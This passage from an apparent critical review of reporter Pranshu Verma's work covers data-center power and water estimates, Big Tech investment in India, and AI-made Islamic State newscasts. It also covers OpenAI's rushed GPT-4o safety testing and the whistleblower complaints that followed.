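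Arizona Public Service expected data centers to account for 55 percent of its future electricity needs, and another utility, Salt River Project, attributed about half of its projected growth through fiscal 2029 to them. In February 2024, the Arizona Corporation Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, approved an 8 percent rate increase, about $10.50 a month for the average customer. It rejected a plan to spend nearly $4 million to bring power to hundreds of Navajo homes. A spokeswoman cited concerns about how the money would be used and said customers weren't responsible for extending electricity to all tribal areas. In 2021, the commission had approved $1.25 million for Navajo connections.

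EHN summarized Verma's story under the headline *Big Tech's power needs leave Navajo families in the dark*, which goes further than his evidence. He documented that regulators refused a small sum for the homes while utilities prepared to spend heavily on growth, but he did not show that the homes would have had power without data centers. Arizona Public Service said the increase recovered money it had already spent, and that data center customers would pay for any grid upgrades their projects required. The story's evidence of harm is firmer in Randolph, a historically Black town near a gas plant that Salt River Project is expanding. One of the utility's board members said demand from data centers was part of the reason for the expansion.

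Both problems remain. More than 10,000 Navajo families still had no electricity in July 2025, although crews were extending lines, according to AFP's *Faced with US heat waves, the Navajo push for power -- and A/C* (2025). Axios' *Arizona emerges as test case for AI's energy and water crunch* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Kevin Thompson, a member of the Arizona commission, said the state's utilities had to double in four to five years what they had taken more than a century to build. He asked how they could do that without charging existing customers.

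### A bottle of water per email

In September 2024, Verma and Tan estimated the water and electricity used for a single AI reply in *A Bottle of Water Per Email*. They worked with Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, who co-wrote a paper on AI's water use. Ren estimated that a 100-word email written by GPT-4 at an average US data center uses 519 milliliters of water and 0.14 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Crouse (2024) reported the water figure in *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle*. AI's water use is hard to calculate partly because data centers can use more electricity in place of water for cooling, as operators do in several Arizona towns that discourage water cooling.

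The method multiplies the energy for one reply by the water that each kilowatt-hour requires. In the paper's US averages, cooling the data center takes about 0.55 liters per kilowatt-hour, and generating the electricity consumes another 3.14 liters at power plants. A reply that uses 0.14 kilowatt-hours therefore takes 77 milliliters for cooling and 440 for generation, or 517 in all, which almost matches the published figure. Power plants account for about 85 percent of that water. Roughly half of their share evaporates from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, and most of that would evaporate whether or not anyone used a chatbot.

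The weak point in the Post's estimate is its energy figure of 140 watt-hours per prompt. Ren's paper had assumed about 4 watt-hours for the older GPT-3. Andy Masley, a critic of claims about AI's environmental impact, checks the Post's figure in *I might have found the specific way*. The servers that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts, so 140 watt-hours would run a whole server for 50 seconds, but a server answers many people at once and each reply takes a few seconds.

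Ren had not published his calculation, so Masley also tried to reconstruct the error. He inferred from Ren's remarks on a podcast that Ren had started with a smaller model, Llama-3-70B, and multiplied by about 26 because GPT-4 was rumored to be that much larger. But GPT-4 reportedly used only a fraction of its parameters for each word, which would make that step about six times too high. Masley also argued that the Llama measurements came from test equipment 4 to 20 times less efficient than commercial systems. After adding two smaller corrections, he calculated that Ren's estimate was 54 to 270 times too high. That range relies on a leaked description of GPT-4 and multiplies errors that may overlap, but the server check alone makes 140 watt-hours implausible.

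Google has since published a figure of 0.26 milliliters per query for its Gemini chatbot, about 2,000 times less than the Post's 519 milliliters. Part of the gap arises because the Post also counted water used by power plants. Masley compares Google's number with cooling water alone, which cuts the Post's figure to 77 milliliters, still about 300 times Google's. If Masley's corrections are right, the cooling water for a GPT-4 email was really between 0.3 and 1.4 milliliters, and most of the gap would be due to a mistake in the original energy estimate. Newer chips and models could then explain at most a five- or sixfold difference, some of which may come from differences in data centers and reply lengths.

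In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Masley said he knew of no major researcher who had found that individual chatbot use added up to something worth worrying about. That doesn't show whether a large data center is a problem for the town around it. Verma and Tan took their local figures from records, not from Ren's calculation. Google's facilities used nearly a quarter of the water available in The Dalles, Oregon, which the company disclosed only after a newspaper fought it in court. In West Des Moines, Iowa, data centers run by companies such as Microsoft used about 6 percent of the district's water.

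### Technology investment in India

As New Delhi bureau chief, Verma covered the same expansion in India, which was trying to attract it. In December 2025, he reported in *Amazon, Microsoft, and Google pledged a combined $67.5B in Indian investments* that the three companies had made these commitments since October, with 80 percent of the total coming in December. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon pledged $35 billion, Microsoft $17.5 billion and Google $15 billion, and total data center investment in India exceeded $200 billion by February 2026.

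These are promises spread over several years. Google's covers five years and Microsoft's four, or about $3 billion and $4.4 billion a year.

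## What has he reported about military uses of AI and safety inside AI companies?

Verma's fullest story about AI and armed conflict is about propaganda. The Washington Post's *These ISIS news anchors are AI fakes. Their propaganda is real* (May 2024) describes News Harvest, a series of videos in which AI-generated presenters read Islamic State news. Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* (2024) lists Verma as the story's only reporter.

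### AI presenters for the Islamic State

On March 15, 2024, an Islamic State supporter who used the name Al Kurdi 500 argued on a private messaging server that AI would make it easy to produce daily news videos in the style of Al Jazeera. A week later, Islamic State members killed at least 133 people at a concert hall near Moscow. Four days after the attack, another supporter, Hisad, posted the first episode. It lasted 92 seconds, and its presenter, in a helmet and fatigues, called the killings a normal part of the war between the Islamic State and its enemies. Six episodes had appeared by the time Verma's story ran, with reports on the group's operations in countries including Niger, Syria and Nigeria.

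There is good evidence that supporters made these videos with AI. SITE Intelligence Group, which tracks extremists online, gave the Post the videos and chat messages in which Hisad discussed the presenter's face. The evidence linking the videos to the Islamic State's leadership is weaker. The presenters read dispatches from the Islamic State's official outlets, but Steven Stalinsky, who runs the Middle East Media Research Institute, said the Islamic State's official arm had not made the episodes and that they might not match its strategy. The story shows only that a supporter was behind the "ISIS news anchors" in its headline.

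The Islamic State once had a professional video operation, al-Hayat, whose polished films helped it recruit abroad until Western attacks shut the operation down. AI let supporters make videos without a studio, presenter or voice actor. They used text-to-speech software and video generators, according to ICSVE, a research center on violent extremism. Verma wrote that such content now cost a fraction of what it used to, but he gave no figures and could not identify the software. Some supporters recommended the voice-cloning tool from ElevenLabs, a company that had appeared in his phone-scam story the year before. ElevenLabs did not respond to the Post. AI's effect is clearest in the speed of production, since a volunteer had a newscast out within four days of the attack.

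Nobody in the story had measured the videos' effect on viewers, and it includes no viewing figures or examples of recruits drawn in by an episode. Rita Katz, SITE's co-founder, called AI "a game changer" for the group, and Aaron Zelin of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy said it could help homegrown extremism spread. These are forecasts by people who know the subject well. Katz also argued that technology companies would find propaganda harder to moderate if it looked like an ordinary newscast. That is plausible for copies on X or Telegram, but Hisad posted the first episode on a private platform, where most viewers were presumably already supporters. Rocket.Chat, one of the services supporters use, said it could not remove messages because it does not host them.

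Some supporters disliked the videos for religious reasons. One, Hamed 123, told Hisad that Islamic law forbids images of living beings. In early May Hisad replied that a sheikh had agreed and told him to blur the presenter's face. Later episodes show a cartoonish figure with obscured features. The Centre for Information Resilience's *ISKP*, an independent report on the same broadcasts, found that supporters also objected to the synthetic voices, because developers had trained the software on the voices of "disbelievers". They encouraged Hisad to read the news himself over an animated flag, but he went on posting AI newscasts.

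Verma also reported that al-Qaeda affiliates were interested in AI, though at a beginner's level. In February 2024, one affiliate announced online AI workshops, and the next day it and another affiliate released a 50-page guide to chatbots. The guide gave a basic overview of ChatGPT and included Arabic translations of articles from outlets such as Wired.

### Weapons and the companies that make them

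Verma wrote about the US military and video gaming in June 2022, three months after he joined the Post, but this defense coverage was not about AI.

His record on defense technology is still small. One story from 2026 can be firmly attributed to him, published on July 30, almost three weeks before Roush reported his appointment to the beat. He was therefore writing for the Post while its delayed layoffs were still in progress, although that does not prove he was being laid off himself.

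In *A shrinking weapons stockpile is testing the Pentagon's sweeping new strategy*, Verma reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told more than a dozen leading defense technology firms at a meeting in late June that the Pentagon needed help refilling its arsenal quickly. Hegseth asked each executive what stood in the way of producing more weapons, according to people who described the meeting. Several blamed slow Pentagon contracting and start-ups' difficulty raising enough money upfront for large production runs and expensive research. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also carried the story.

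Those answers serve the companies' interests, because faster contracts and earlier money would help them even if they could not fill the orders. Jerry McGinn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, raised a doubt the executives had not, saying that mass-producing a weapon is different from building one. The Pentagon's acting press secretary, Joel Valdez, replied that the department was transforming how it fights and buys, which does not address whether the companies can mass-produce their weapons.

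Verma's colleagues have covered AI in combat more directly than he has. Examples include *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024) and *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026), which reports on a start-up that is building armed humanlike robots.

### The call for a right to warn

In the summer of 2024 Verma and his colleagues published three stories in six weeks about safety at AI companies, chiefly OpenAI. The first, *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*, by Verma and Tiku on June 4, was about a public letter in which 13 current and former employees of AI companies warned of grave risks to humanity and said the companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight.

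The letter asked companies to commit to not enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of AI's risks, setting up an anonymous process for raising concerns, and supporting a culture of criticism. It also asked them not to retaliate against employees who share confidential information with the public after other channels have failed.

Verma and Tiku described the letter's signers as coming from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to VentureBeat, eleven of the thirteen had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the other two were a former DeepMind researcher and a current one who had once worked at Anthropic. The letter is therefore much better evidence of discontent at OpenAI than across the industry. VentureBeat also quoted the letter's most alarming phrase, that losing control of autonomous AI could end in "human extinction". Verma and Tiku described the danger more mildly, writing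 that AI systems could "cause significant death".

One signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the Post that he left OpenAI because he had lost hope that it would act responsibly. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" but did not say whether it would accept the four commitments. Anthropic and Google did not reply before publication.

### One week to test GPT-4o

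The letter gave few details about what had gone wrong inside a company, but Verma's next story gave some. It ran on July 12 as *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, and the Sun Journal in Maine reprinted it. Grassley (2024), a letter from the Iowa senator Chuck Grassley to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credits the story to Verma and unnamed co-authors.

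In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. It then created a "preparedness" team to look for catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. GPT-4o, the model that would run ChatGPT, was the first big chance to apply the new procedure. Three people familiar with the matter, who the Post left unnamed because they feared retaliation, said that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry so that OpenAI could meet its May launch date. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

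A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations had taken one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but insisted that a week was enough. He said he had warned company leaders in April, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that time would be short. They had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team held dry runs in the weeks before and lined up human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leadership, that the group would have little time.

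OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. She said it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future.

The one-week duration is the best-supported finding in the story because both sides agree on it. They disagree about whether a week was enough, and neither gave the Post test results that would settle the question. The headline is easy to misread because the source who used the word "failed" was describing the process. According to the story, employees expected the model to pass.

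Grassley overstated the finding while pressing OpenAI for records. He wrote that the article quoted multiple employees admitting that the company had "squeezed" and "skirted" its protocols. Both words came from the same OpenAI representative, who said he did not think the company had skirted the tests.

OpenAI's own account of the testing, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), describes a longer effort. More than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, tried to make versions of the model misbehave from early March until late June. This is compatible with Verma's report, because the week he described was for the separate preparedness evaluations. Part of the outside testing took place after the model's public release. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release only a model that it rated "medium" risk or lower once safeguards were in place, but it did not publish the full account of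 how GPT-4o had met that standard until August 8, nearly three months after the launch.

Complaints continued after the promise of more time. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. The brief adds that OpenAI released its Deep Research tool that February before publishing the tool's safety report. On August 10, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying a model called Astra because hackers might use it to outmatch human defenders, and that Anthropic had stopped testing its own AI on cybersecurity problems after disclosing breaches.

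### What a rushed test says about danger

Verma's story shows that OpenAI set a launch date and then made its safety evaluations fit it, which is a good reason to trust the company's assurances less. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the Post that outsiders had no meaningful assurance that companies were following their internal policies or that credible methods supported those policies.

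It is much weaker evidence about how dangerous AI is. A hurried test may miss a dangerous ability, but the model may also be harmless. The employees who complained about GPT-4o did not say that it could help anyone build a biological weapon. Finding that out requires evidence of what a model can do when capable people try to misuse it, and how well its safeguards stop them. The reasons for the Astra delay, unlike the timetable for GPT-4o, bear on that question.

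The larger dispute is over whether AI could escape human control, which depends on forecasts about systems that did not exist in 2024. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the June letter. Verma's July story also reported that many AI researchers considered such risks speculative and a distraction from more pressing harms. The employees' testimony deserves weight because they knew the companies from inside. But they knew most about how their employers behaved, and they could be right about that without being right about human extinction.

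### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The day after the GPT-4o story, The Washington Post (2024) reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. The reporters were Verma, Cat Zakrzewski and Nitasha Tiku, according to eDiscovery Today (2024). They relied mainly on a seven-page letter to the SEC, which they obtained from Grassley's office.

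The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower payments and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. The agreements also banned staff from disparaging the company, with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade secret laws. An anonymous whistleblower said the contracts showed employees that the company did not want them talking to regulators.

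The letter asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every agreement containing a nondisclosure clause, tell past and current employees about their rights, and pay a fine for each improper agreement. Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation.

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that the company had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process. She did not address the alleged consent requirement or the waiver of payments.

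The story establishes that the complaint existed and what it alleged. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* carried an Associated Press report based on the same letter. The AP also got its copy from Grassley's office, so its report confirms the letter but not the accusations in it. The law firm's press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), calls the agreements illegal outright, which is an advocate's conclusion. The Post's headline attributed the claim of illegality to the whistleblowers, and its story quoted almost nothing from the agreements.

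In a letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan raised a related practice. They wrote that people who left OpenAI stood to lose all their vested equity, meaning company shares they had already earned, if they criticized the company (Warren and Trahan, 2024). In his letter of August 1, Grassley asked OpenAI whether it had rewritten its agreements and how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose something to federal authorities. He asked for answers by August 15.

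Google faced accusations similar to those against OpenAI. Chris Baker, a San Francisco lawyer, told the Post he had won a $27 million settlement in December 2023 for Google employees who claimed that confidentiality agreements blocked whistleblowing. Baker thought many employers accepted the risk of a lawsuit because a leak could cost them far more.

### What the law protects

The complaint relied on the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Whistleblower Network News reported that the agreements potentially violated the act. SEC rules under the act bar companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency, even if those people have signed confidentiality agreements.

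This does little for an engineer who thinks a week of testing was too short. OpenAI's promise to the White House was voluntary, so breaking it was not in itself illegal, and the SEC would have an interest only if the company had misled investors. The June letter had made the same objection, that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while most of the risks that worried its signers were not yet regulated. The whistleblowers' letter to the SEC also cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

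California has since closed part of the gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The act bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing or gagging certain employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. In May 2025, Grassley had introduced a federal bill with a similar aim.

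The California act is narrower than the June letter asked for. It covers employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it protects what they tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with the power to act. It does not protect disclosures to the public, so people who took their concerns to a newspaper, as Verma's sources on GPT-4o did, could not rely on it.
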